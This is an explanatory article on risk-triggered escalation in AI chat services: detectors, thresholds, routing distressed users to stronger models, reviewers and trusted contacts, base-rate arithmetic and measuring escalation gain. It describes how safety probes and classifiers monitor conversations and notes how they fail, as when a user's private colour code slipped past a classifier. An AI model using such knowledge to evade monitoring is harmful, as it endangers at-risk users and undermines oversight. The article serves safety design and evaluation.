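# Risk-triggered escalation to more capable AI models as a safety mechanism

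## What risk-triggered escalation is

Risk-triggered escalation is a safety mechanism for AI services that talk with the public. Software scores each conversation for signs of serious risk, such as a user planning suicide. If the score is high enough, the service hands the conversation to a stronger AI model, a model trained for that kind of conversation, a human reviewer or someone close to the user. All other conversations stay with the ordinary model. Hospitals have used a similar system for ward patients since 1989, and most of the evidence on whether escalation changes outcomes comes from hospital trials.

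### The three parts

The *risk detector* gives each conversation a score that estimates how likely it is to involve serious risk. The detector can be a small text classifier, a language model instructed to look for danger, or a *probe*, which is a small model trained on the internal activations of the language model that is already running. When the score reaches the *threshold*, the service passes the conversation to the *escalation target*. Below the threshold, the *default model* keeps answering.

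Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the first two parts as one line of arithmetic. If X stands for the activations, f for the probe, b for a constant and σ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, then

flag = 1 if σ(f(X) + b) > τ, and 0 otherwise,

where τ is the threshold. Their probe looks for requests for help with cyberattacks, but the same step works for any risk. Raising τ produces fewer flags without any retraining of the probe.

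*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho et al., 2026) describes a system from the digital health company Sword Health. A lightweight classifier processes each user message along with all earlier turns and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. A slower reasoning model re-checks flagged messages to rule out metaphor, exaggeration and talk of past events. If the second check confirms the risk, the system gives clinical guidance to the model already in the conversation, which writes the reply. This is a borderline case of escalation because the target is the default model with new instructions.

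### Why not give everyone the strongest model

A service could skip the detector and use its best model for everything. If that model costs ten times as much per conversation as the default, using it for every conversation multiplies the bill by ten, while using it for 1% of them adds 9%.

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in 2025 with a ChatGPT router that sent harder questions to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to the Ukrainian outlet dev.ua, the router raised free users' use of those models from under 1% to 7%, which was expensive. By December OpenAI had removed it for free users and subscribers on the cheapest plan. The Decoder reported that daily engagement had fallen because the reasoning models were often much slower. The router selected for difficulty, not risk, but using a stronger model adds expense and delay in either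 case. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company cut default thinking time in January 2026 because users preferred faster responses, and that free users did not get GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship reasoning model, when it launched that July.

People also choose models for reasons such as tone or speed, and escalation overrides that choice. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) states that ChatGPT's safety router acts regardless of which model the person first selected. Overriding the choice only for flagged messages limits the intrusion.

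The limit is much tighter when the escalation target is a person. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that 137 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals. Automated screening can reduce how much clinicians have to read. In the paper's audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs several of the researchers, screening left 344 for clinicians to review.

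### Neighbouring mechanisms

Most research on sending queries to different models aims to save money. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys two approaches: *routing*, which picks a model based on the query itself, and *cascading*, which tries a cheap model first and moves up only if the answer looks inadequate. The decision rule can look identical to a risk threshold. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), for example, describes a router that uses the strong model when its estimated chance of giving the better answer passes a cutoff. But that score predicts answer quality rather than risk. A difficulty score would leave a message like "I've found someone to take the dog, so that's everything sorted" with the cheap model, because it is short and easy to answer. A risk detector with access to the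 previous twenty messages might flag it.

Some cost routers have an advantage here because they directly estimate how much the stronger model would improve the answer. Moslem and Kelleher describe a translation router whose developers identified that improvement as the best signal to route on. A risk score doesn't provide this information, since the default model may already handle a very dangerous conversation as well as any other model would. A service has to separately measure the *escalation gain*, which is the default model's failure rate minus the escalation target's on the same flagged conversations. If the gain is zero, escalating those conversations doesn't reduce the failure rate.

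A system can also respond to the same flag by refusing instead of escalating. *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) describes a system that blocks ordinary generation when the risk level is moderate or high and shows the user a fixed safety script recommending support from a trusted person or a professional. A fixed script is predictable and contains nothing harmful unless its writers put it there, but it cannot ask a follow-up question or respond to what the user has just written. The purpose of escalation is to keep such replies possible.

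Anthropic uses the same three parts to route requests in the opposite direction. Its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5, and that flagged requests in areas such as biology and offensive cybersecurity go to a less capable model. A less capable model is safer in these areas because the danger is that a user might use the model's abilities to harm other people. When a user is in distress, the concern is a clumsy or harmful answer, which a more capable model should be better at avoiding.

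Finally, a service can escalate only the judgement. In Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe that needs little computation screens all traffic for attempts to extract dangerous information, and a more powerful classifier re-examines what the probe flags. The classifier determines whether to block the exchange, and no other model takes over the answering. Because a flag from the probe no longer means a refusal, the system can tolerate more false alarms at that stage. Anthropic's earlier single-stage classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, while the new arrangement adds about 1%. Similarly, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a probe that passed only its uncertain cases to a larger model, under 10% of the total, missed fewer attacks than the larger model did alone. A service can also escalate the judgement first and the response afterwards, as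 Sword Health's system does.

### The hospital counterpart

Patients on general wards often deteriorate for a long time before anyone notices, even though their vital signs have usually changed. Clinicians call a delayed or absent response "failure to rescue", and many hospitals have set up *rapid response systems* to prevent it. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* (Holmes, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes the two parts of these systems. The *afferent limb* monitors vital signs and triggers the call, and the *efferent limb* is the person or team, trained in critical illness, who answers it. Liverpool Hospital in Sydney had the first such team, according to *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, and in 2006 the idea of a rapid response system united the various national models.

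*Impact of a Local Low-Cost Ward-Based Response System* describes a Canadian hospital where the nurse rings the senior resident on a portable phone if a patient meets any one of seven criteria. These include a systolic blood pressure below 100 or above 200, a pulse below 40 or above 120, and "serious concern" on the nurse's part. Other hospitals combine the signs into an early warning score. The National Early Warning Score runs from 0, when every vital sign is normal, to 20. In the scheme that Holmes and colleagues describe, a practitioner with critical-care skills is called in when the score reaches 6. Here the score serves as the risk detector, 6 is the threshold, and the practitioner is the escalation target.

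Holmes and colleagues add that rescue still fails in hospitals with an established system. Most of these failures occur in the afferent limb, when staff don't take the measurement, don't recognise what it means or don't call for help.

The comparison with hospital monitoring is weak for chat services in two ways. First, nurses measure blood pressure whether or not the patient complains, at least twice a day for acutely unwell patients in the hospital that Holmes and colleagues studied, but a chat service has only what the user decides to type. People often disclose distress gradually and indirectly, as *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) points out, and some disguise it. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who set up a private code of shapes and colours, in which red meant being about to self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the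 code, the safety classifier did not flag the risk. Second, even experts who can read the whole transcript do not fully agree on when the risk began. When more than one psychologist in the Sword Health study judged a conversation unsafe, they placed the start of the risk at the same turn 61% of the time and more than one turn apart 25% of the time.

Escalating to a stronger model is also a weaker response than sending a hospital rapid response team. The team reaches a patient in a bed, has their name and history on file, and can treat them on the spot or move them to intensive care. A chat user may be anonymous, may be in any country and can close the window, and a stronger model can offer them only better text. Hospital evidence is therefore a fair guide to how staff behave when alarms reach them, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a better-written reply keeps anybody safe.

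### Four measures and a worked example

The *base rate* is the share of users, or of messages, that really involve the risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, which puts 1.2 million people in the first group and 560,000 in the second, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

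OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The estimates are also based on signs in text, so the 0.15% excludes someone who intends suicide but types nothing explicit, and it might include a novelist researching a chapter.

A service with a million weekly users and the same base rate would have 1,500 true cases if the estimate were exact. In this example, its detector has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of true cases, and a *specificity* of 99%, meaning it leaves 99% of harmless cases alone. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

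| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Harmless cases | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 1,350 of the 1,500. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. The *positive predictive value*, also called precision, is the share of flags that are right: 1,350 out of 11,335, or about 12%. In general, with base rate p,

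positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

A detector that sounds excellent is thus wrong about seven of every eight users it flags, because harmless users outnumber the others by more than 600 to one. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its estimates. It says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall (sensitivity), and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

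The 12% positive predictive value depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% increases it only to 13%, while raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% increases it to 57%.

The base rate matters just as much, and published figures are easy to misread without it. Areias and colleagues report a precision of 92% for Sword Health's detector, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85%. But 264 of their 400 test conversations were risky. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the detector would flag 1,380 true cases and nearly 150,000 harmless ones among the million users, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the safe test conversations were based on mental-health posts, which are harder to tell from real danger than a request for a recipe. Ash's base rate falls between these two. Stamatis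 and colleagues' clinicians found six true cases in a random sample of 600 conversations, or 1%. The language model that screened conversations for their audit flagged all six and five others, for a precision of 55%. Six cases are too few to establish its sensitivity, which could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

Each of the 9,985 harmless flags leads to a *false escalation*. Sending these conversations to a stronger model is a modest expense, but human reviewers would need about 1,900 hours a week, or 47 full-time staff, to read all 11,335 flagged conversations at ten minutes each.

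The 150 *missed cases* in the table are only those the detector never flags. A case also counts as missed if the flag comes too late or nobody acts on it. Late flags are common enough to matter. Sword Health's system first flagged the risk two or more turns after the psychologists did in 55 of the 264 risky conversations.

The example counts users over a week, and counting messages instead changes the numbers. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, a third of its figure for users. Scoring every message also gives each harmless user many chances to be flagged. If each message had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, someone who sent 50 harmless messages in a week would have about a 40% chance of at least one escalation. The true figure would be lower because one person's messages resemble each other, but a detector with 99% specificity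 per message is still much worse than the one in the table.

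## Choosing where a flagged conversation goes

The detector in the worked example flags 9,985 harmless users a week, and how much this affects them depends on where the service sends their conversations. A switch to a slower model might delay them by a few seconds, while a report to the police could do them much more harm.

Possible targets also differ in what they can do that the default model can't, how many conversations they can handle, and who sees what the user typed. A stronger model responds quickly and doesn't require anyone else to read the conversation. A person can contact someone or send help, but people are slower and scarcer, and they have to read something the user probably thought was private.

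### A stronger or specialised model

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking. According to OpenAI, its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to trick with adversarial prompts, which are messages written to make a model break its rules. OpenAI trains these models with a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers.

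OpenAI used its existing router, which already sent harder questions to reasoning models, and added distress as another reason to switch.

By 28 September OpenAI was testing the system on real conversations, and users had noticed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained it in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. The router handled each message separately, and each switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Turley also gave a broader trigger than "acute distress", saying the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The new model would be either a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations.

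The Decoder reported that users had identified one target as a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Users also found a second variant, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to receive requests for something possibly illegal. Some users complained that the switching was patronising and poorly explained.

Routing one message at a time keeps the intrusion small, but it can miss risks that depend on earlier messages. A user might disclose a suicide plan in one message and ask about train times in the next. If the detector gives too little weight to the earlier message, the question about trains goes back to the default model. A service could avoid this by keeping the stronger model for the rest of the conversation after one flag, but that would use more computing, add delay and prolong the mistake whenever the flag was wrong.

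OpenAI changed the target within days. On 3 October, it updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast chat model, and wrote that the model now performed "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on questions involving distress. From then on, if a user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT, the router sent the sensitive parts of the conversation to GPT-5 Instant for a faster response. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits the same update with a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards.

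If OpenAI was right that the two models performed equally well, the escalation gain from Instant to Thinking was about zero, and it made sense to stop making distressed users wait. But after this change, the router no longer switched models for people already using GPT-5 Instant, though it still moved people using the older GPT-4o to a different model when the detector fired.

That December, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that those users also lost the switch to specially prepared models in moments of distress. OpenAI responded that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks. That is a reasonable defence if the benchmarks resemble real crises and the new default is as good as the models the router used to switch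 to, because it then also protects people whose distress the detector would have missed. The defence is weaker if the new default is only better than the previous one, because a stronger model might do better still.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, along with the original GPT-5 models. GPT-4o's removal ended one of the clearest cases in which a safety switch changed which model answered.

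### What ChatGPT does in late 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick replies and longer reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). Previously ChatGPT had switched between separate models. With a single model, escalation can mean letting the model reason for longer.

On 14 September OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for the same subscribers, but its *ChatGPT release notes* include an exception: "ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety purposes." The October version of its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* repeated the exception without naming the model that takes over. By late November OpenAI had deleted that sentence from the page without explanation.

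The deletion is only weak evidence that safety switching has stopped. OpenAI also removed the surrounding sentences about automatic switching while updating the page for GPT-6.2, so this may just have been routine editing. Paying subscribers probably still get an automatic switch in some sensitive conversations, but OpenAI's documentation does not show which model they get or whether it is a different one.

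According to the November page, Free and Go users, by contrast, get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, for both ordinary chat and the "Think" option meant for harder questions. OpenAI hasn't documented on that page whether users in distress are moved from Luna to a stronger model.

Another OpenAI feature gives ChatGPT context from earlier conversations. On Monday, someone might mention wanting to die, then on Thursday ask an ordinary-looking question about medication in a new chat. Even a more capable model would lack the context if it saw only Thursday's chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries" for suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the earlier conversation, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses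 only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. The default model can then refuse to give a detail or try to calm the situation, so the conversation doesn't have to move to another model.

Safety summaries avoid most of the delay of escalation but create a privacy risk that simply switching models doesn't. The service has to keep a record that a particular person may be suicidal or dangerous, and an error in that record can affect later chats. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, which is good but leaves room for mistakes about a very sensitive subject.

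### Human reviewers

A human reviewer can do things that a chat reply cannot, such as closing an account or calling the police. OpenAI's post *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes how the company reviews threats to other people. When OpenAI's systems detect a user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team trained on the company's usage policies, which can ban the user. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may refer the case to law enforcement.

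At that time OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A police visit might save a suicidal person's life, but people who expect one may stop telling the chatbot anything, which would leave both reviewers and better models with no information to act on. The trade-off is different for threats to others because the potential victim hasn't agreed to the risk and can't protect themselves.

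OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026) and no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February (OpenAI, *An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026), so 200 referrals in a quarter is about one for every 4.5 million weekly users. This could reflect careful reviewers, a very high threshold or a detector that misses a lot. To tell which, we would need to know how many conversations the reviewers read and what happened after the referrals. The Community Safety Report that OpenAI plans to publish in 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026) would be a natural place for those figures.

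Capacity is the main obstacle to using reviewers more widely. Reading one conversation from each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate for suicidal planning or intent, at ten minutes each, would take 200,000 hours a week. That is the work of 5,000 full-time staff, not counting time spent on false alarms. Staff would also need to work nights and weekends, because cases left until Monday morning would be missed.

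Some responses to a threat of violence need no reviewer. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would become more conservative with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. The company is also preparing to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone is fixated on violence or seriously harming another person. Ending a chat is instant and takes almost no resources, but it also removes any chance to talk the person down. It would be a poor response to suicidal thoughts, because much of the aim there is to keep the person talking.

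Child sexual abuse material goes to the authorities more readily than an ambiguous threat does. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes using classifiers and blocklists to detect and report such material. A match with a list of known material leaves much less to interpret than an angry message about a colleague. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* added interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help, so a flag in this area can lead to these as well as a report.

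### Parents and trusted contacts

Someone who knows the user can knock on their door or sit with them for the evening, which neither a model nor a stranger at OpenAI can do. But the service needs to know whom to contact, and contacting that person discloses something very personal about the user.

OpenAI started with teenagers, through parental controls announced in September 2025 that let a parent link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* quotes the company as saying that a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation if its systems detect potential harm. If the team finds signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push alert.

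Parents can't read their teenager's conversations by default, and linking the accounts requires the teenager's permission. When OpenAI does send an alert, it promises to share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. Including emergency responders goes further than OpenAI's self-harm policy as of August 2025. Even a limited alert can do harm if the parent is causing the distress, and a reviewer who sees only the chat may not know that.

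Adults got their own version on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. The user opens ChatGPT's settings and names one adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. Until they accept, the feature is inactive.
3. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
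4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a brief message by email, text or in the app.

The message gives only a general reason, that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, and asks the contact to check in. It includes a link to expert guidance but no transcript or details of the chat. Either side can end the arrangement at any time.

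According to an OpenAI help page, no human reviews the conversation and the contact isn't notified unless the user receives the warning in step 3. Warning the user is much fairer than alerting the contact secretly, and some people will call their contact as soon as they see the warning. But someone determined not to involve anyone also learns that they've triggered the system, and roughly what triggered it. They can then remove the contact, close the app or choose their words more carefully next time, much as the Ash user did with a private code of shapes and colours.

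An hour is also a long time in a crisis, and even after the message is sent, the contact may not read it until morning. Trusted Contact is therefore a poor replacement for a good immediate reply, and OpenAI doesn't present it as one. ChatGPT still directs people to crisis lines and emergency services.

The opt-in reduces the number of reviewers needed. If 1% of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate had a trusted contact, reviewing one ten-minute conversation for each of them would take about 50 full-time staff instead of 5,000. But there would be no one to notify for the other 99%, even if detection were perfect and review were instant.

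So it matters a lot whether people know about Trusted Contact, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) suggests that many don't. The reporter, her editor and several other users she asked had never received a prompt about it. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT then set up an account and saw no mention of the feature during setup. When she asked the chatbot about it by voice, it first replied that she might be thinking of another app, and it acknowledged the feature only after the reporter insisted.

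OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work in voice conversations. In text conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who seems suicidal and in significant distress. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers. NPR's test involved one new account and a handful of existing users, so it is weak evidence of how many people have enrolled, but it shows that a new user can finish signing up without learning that the option exists. OpenAI also limits the feature to personal accounts, which excludes people using ChatGPT through a company or university workspace.

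The experts NPR interviewed mostly liked the idea but worried about the timing. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, thought everyone should ideally be offered it before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist whose organisation runs peer support groups, found the set-up simple but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. People in her focus groups had asked for something similar that they could arrange in advance, while thinking clearly.

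Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. They are therefore among the least likely to name a contact when a chatbot suggests it, and a prompt that appears only during a crisis reaches them when this belief may be strongest. Adding a prompt at sign-up would be an easy improvement, but it would mildly annoy hundreds of millions of people who will never need it, which may be why there isn't one.

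### Sending suspected misuse to a weaker model

Anthropic has sent some flagged requests down to a less capable model since it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. With a user in distress, the failure to avoid is a bad reply, but with an attacker it is a good one. The expected harm is then

expected harm = chance that the model helps × damage that its help makes possible.

A stronger model can be harder to trick but allow more harm when it is tricked. To use invented numbers, suppose attackers can trick the strong model 1% of the time, and its help would allow 100 units of damage. They can trick the weaker model 5% of the time, but it knows less, so its help would allow only 2 units. The expected harm per attempt is then 1 unit with the strong model and 0.1 with the weaker one, so the weaker model is safer even though it is easier to trick.

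That only works while the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. In this example, the switch would make things worse if the weaker model's help allowed more than 20 units of damage. A company that keeps making last year's best model the fallback has to check this each time.

Refusing the request would be safer still. OpenAI may refuse some higher-risk biological and cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 or subject them to extra checks, and it admits that these safeguards occasionally affect legitimate work. With a weaker model, a biology student who asks a harmless question still gets an answer, even if it isn't the best one available.

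OpenAI may also move some users to weaker models, though the evidence is thin. In the community forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a user complained that ChatGPT was routing requests for the top model to a mini model. A reply from the company's side said that OpenAI may temporarily limit access to certain models based on account activity, even for paying subscribers, and that access returns automatically once the activity stops. The company declined to give details of the checks and didn't specify what activity counts, so the limits could be a defence against dangerous requests, account sharing or something else.

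Keeping the checks secret is somewhat justified when the user is an attacker, who could use the details to stay just below the threshold. Secrecy is much harder to justify when the user is in distress, because they gain something from knowing that a different model has taken over or that a person may soon read what they wrote.

Switching to a weaker model also does nothing to prevent violence that requires no expertise, such as a planned attack on a neighbour with a kitchen knife. That case needs a human who can judge whether the threat is real.

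For these reasons, a single risk score isn't enough to choose which model should take a conversation. The detector also has to identify the kind of risk, as Sword Health's classifier does when it separates self-harm from harm to others. Misidentifying the kind of risk could be worse than not flagging the conversation. If a suicidal nurse's question about drug toxicity looks like a biology threat, the system could send her to the model least able to notice that she is suicidal. When a conversation shows signs of both self-harm and a biology threat, it seems safer to keep the stronger model and have it withhold the dangerous details.

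### Matching the target to the risk

Sometimes it is best to send a flagged conversation back to the user. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026, can carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, and OpenAI monitors it for signs that it has misunderstood its instructions. When the monitoring finds a possible misunderstanding, ChatGPT may pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review it and decide what to do. This works because the user isn't the source of the danger and knows best what they asked for.

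A service can also send a flagged conversation to more than one place. A suicidal adult with a trusted contact should get a good reply within seconds, whether or not a reviewer later decides to notify that contact.

| Kind of risk | Where to send it | Delay | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress or suicidal thoughts | Stronger or specially trained model, with crisis-line details | Seconds, or minutes with long reasoning | Can only write; no new reader |
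| Serious suicide risk in an adult with a trusted contact | The same model at once, then a reviewer and the contact | Review aimed at under an hour, plus the contact's response time | A stranger reads the chat; the contact learns the general reason |
| Serious self-harm risk in a teenager with a linked account | The same model at once, then a reviewer and a parent | Review time, plus the parent's response time | Disclosure to a parent who may be part of the problem |
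| Risk that builds up over several chats | Default model with a summary of the earlier risk | Almost none | The service stores sensitive notes |
| Planned violence against others | Human reviewer, then police if the threat is imminent | Review time, plus police response | Few reviewers; serious harm from a mistaken referral |
| Known child sexual abuse material | Block and report | Almost none for the block | Disclosure to authorities |
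| Requests for help with biological or cyber attacks | Weaker model, or a refusal | Seconds | Worse answers for legitimate researchers |
| An AI agent misreading its instructions | The user, after a pause | Until the user returns | Interrupted work |

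## Checking that flagged conversations are handled better after escalation

Sending a suicidal user to another model helps only if that model replies better than the default model would have. The operator can't tell this from ordinary logs, because they record only the reply the user received. Someone has to run both models on the same flagged conversations and compare the replies, ideally without knowing which model wrote each one.

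### Escalation gain

The escalation gain is the default model's failure rate on flagged conversations minus the target model's failure rate on the same conversations. A failure is any reply that doesn't meet the service's standard, such as one that ignores a disclosure of suicidal thoughts.

The service in the worked example had 1,500 true cases a week and a detector with 90% sensitivity. If the default model fails 20% of these users and the stronger target model fails 8% (both rates are invented), there are 300 failures a week without escalation. With escalation, 1,350 users go to the target, which fails 108 of them, and the 150 missed users stay with the default model, which fails 30, for a total of 138 failures. Sending all 1,500 users to the target would leave 120.

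The number of failures that escalation prevents is

failures prevented = true cases × sensitivity × escalation gain,

or 1,500 × 0.90 × 0.12 = 162. If the gain is zero, escalation prevents nothing, however dangerous the conversations are and however good the detector is. If the gain is negative, a more sensitive detector makes things worse.

| Change to the example | Failures prevented by escalation | Failures left |
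|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 138 |
| Sensitivity rises from 90% to 99% | 178 | 122 |
| Target fails 4% instead of 8% | 216 | 84 |
| Default fails 10% instead of 20% | 27 | 123 |
| Target fails 20%, the same as the default | 0 | 300 |

Halving the failure rate of the model that receives escalated conversations removes 54 failures, while a nearly perfect detector removes only 16 more. Halving the default model's failure rate removes 15 and also removes most of the reason to escalate, as OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant apparently did.

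The example assumes that the default model fails equally often on flagged and missed cases, which is probably too optimistic. Messages that get past a detector tend to be indirect, and the default model may misread them for the same reason the detector did. If it failed 40% of the 150 missed users, that would be 60 failures instead of 30, and escalation wouldn't prevent any of them.

If both models tell someone who has just taken an overdose to call an ambulance, switching models gains nothing. A request to polish a farewell letter might get a lower risk score but benefit more from switching, if only the more capable model recognizes the letter as a suicide note.

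Risk does affect how much a given gain is worth. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, add up what a request costs in computing, retries and human review, then add the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by the damage it does. With only one kind of failure, and setting aside the value of a good answer, escalation is worthwhile when

escalation gain × damage per failure > extra cost of the target.

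Harms that nobody can sensibly price, such as a severe clinical error, are left out of the sum, and their probability is capped instead. A reply that contributes to a suicide surely belongs in that group. If the cap were a 10% failure rate among true cases, the default model alone would exceed it at 20%, and the escalation system would meet it at 9.2%.

The target also receives the 9,985 harmless users whom the detector flags by mistake, and it may serve them worse. If it gave 5% of them an inferior reply, for example by sending a crisis line to a novelist who wanted help with a chapter, that would be about 500 worse replies a week against 162 failures prevented. The worse replies would usually matter much less than the failures, but a service should still count them, which it can't do with tests that cover only emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most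 mental health evaluations have concentrated on emergencies. Its benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, also covers everyday stress and relationship problems.

### OpenAI's response-quality results

In October 2025, OpenAI published three sets of figures on how well its models handled sensitive conversations. Clinicians compared replies from the new GPT-5 chat model with those of GPT-4o. Automated graders scored the new model and the August version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each sensitive area. OpenAI also estimated how much less often ChatGPT's replies to real users fell short of its standards.

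| Area | Clinicians: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Automated grading: compliant replies, August to October | Real use: fewer replies that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% to 97% | About 80% |

The clinicians' comparison is the most useful one for judging escalation. After the October update, ChatGPT's router moved the sensitive parts of GPT-4o users' conversations to GPT-5 Instant, so the clinicians were comparing roughly the model those users started with and the one they were switched to. Their ratings are decent evidence that the switch improved replies.

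OpenAI published only relative reductions, so its results don't show the size of the escalation gain. A 52% reduction could be a drop from 40% to 19%, a gain of 21 percentage points, or from 4% to 2%, a gain of 2 points. OpenAI also tested difficult conversations rather than a sample of those its router had flagged.

The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of ratings. If half of the replies were undesirable, raters guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians' agreement was better than chance but modest, and OpenAI calls it "fair".

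Small gains are hard to detect even when raters agree. By the standard formula, a study needs about 130 conversations per model for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% failure rate from an 8% one. Distinguishing 10% from 8% takes about 3,200 per model, and disagreement between raters increases both numbers.

In OpenAI's automated scoring, the failure rate on self-harm and suicide fell from 23% to 9%. But this compares two versions of the default model, and OpenAI picked the conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies. It warns that the error rates don't represent average use.

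Automated grading may also be more lenient than clinicians' grading. For psychosis and mania, the automated scores imply an 89% fall in failures, while clinicians saw a 39% fall. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the automated comparison used August's GPT-5 as its baseline and the clinicians' comparison used GPT-4o. I would still be wary of any escalation gain that rests on automated grading alone. The main metric in OpenAI's system card addendum also checks only that a reply contains nothing OpenAI's policies disallow, so a bland, unhelpful reply could pass.

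The figures from real use don't isolate the effect of routing, because OpenAI changed several things in the same period. It retrained the default model, rerouted sensitive conversations, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. If retraining alone had cut the default model's failure rate from 20% to 7%, the rate would have fallen by 65% without any routing.

OpenAI doesn't separate these effects in its descriptions. It credits the falls for psychosis and emotional reliance to the GPT-5 update, and the fall for self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. To isolate the effect of routing, OpenAI would have needed to vary it separately, for example by leaving a random share of flagged conversations with the default model.

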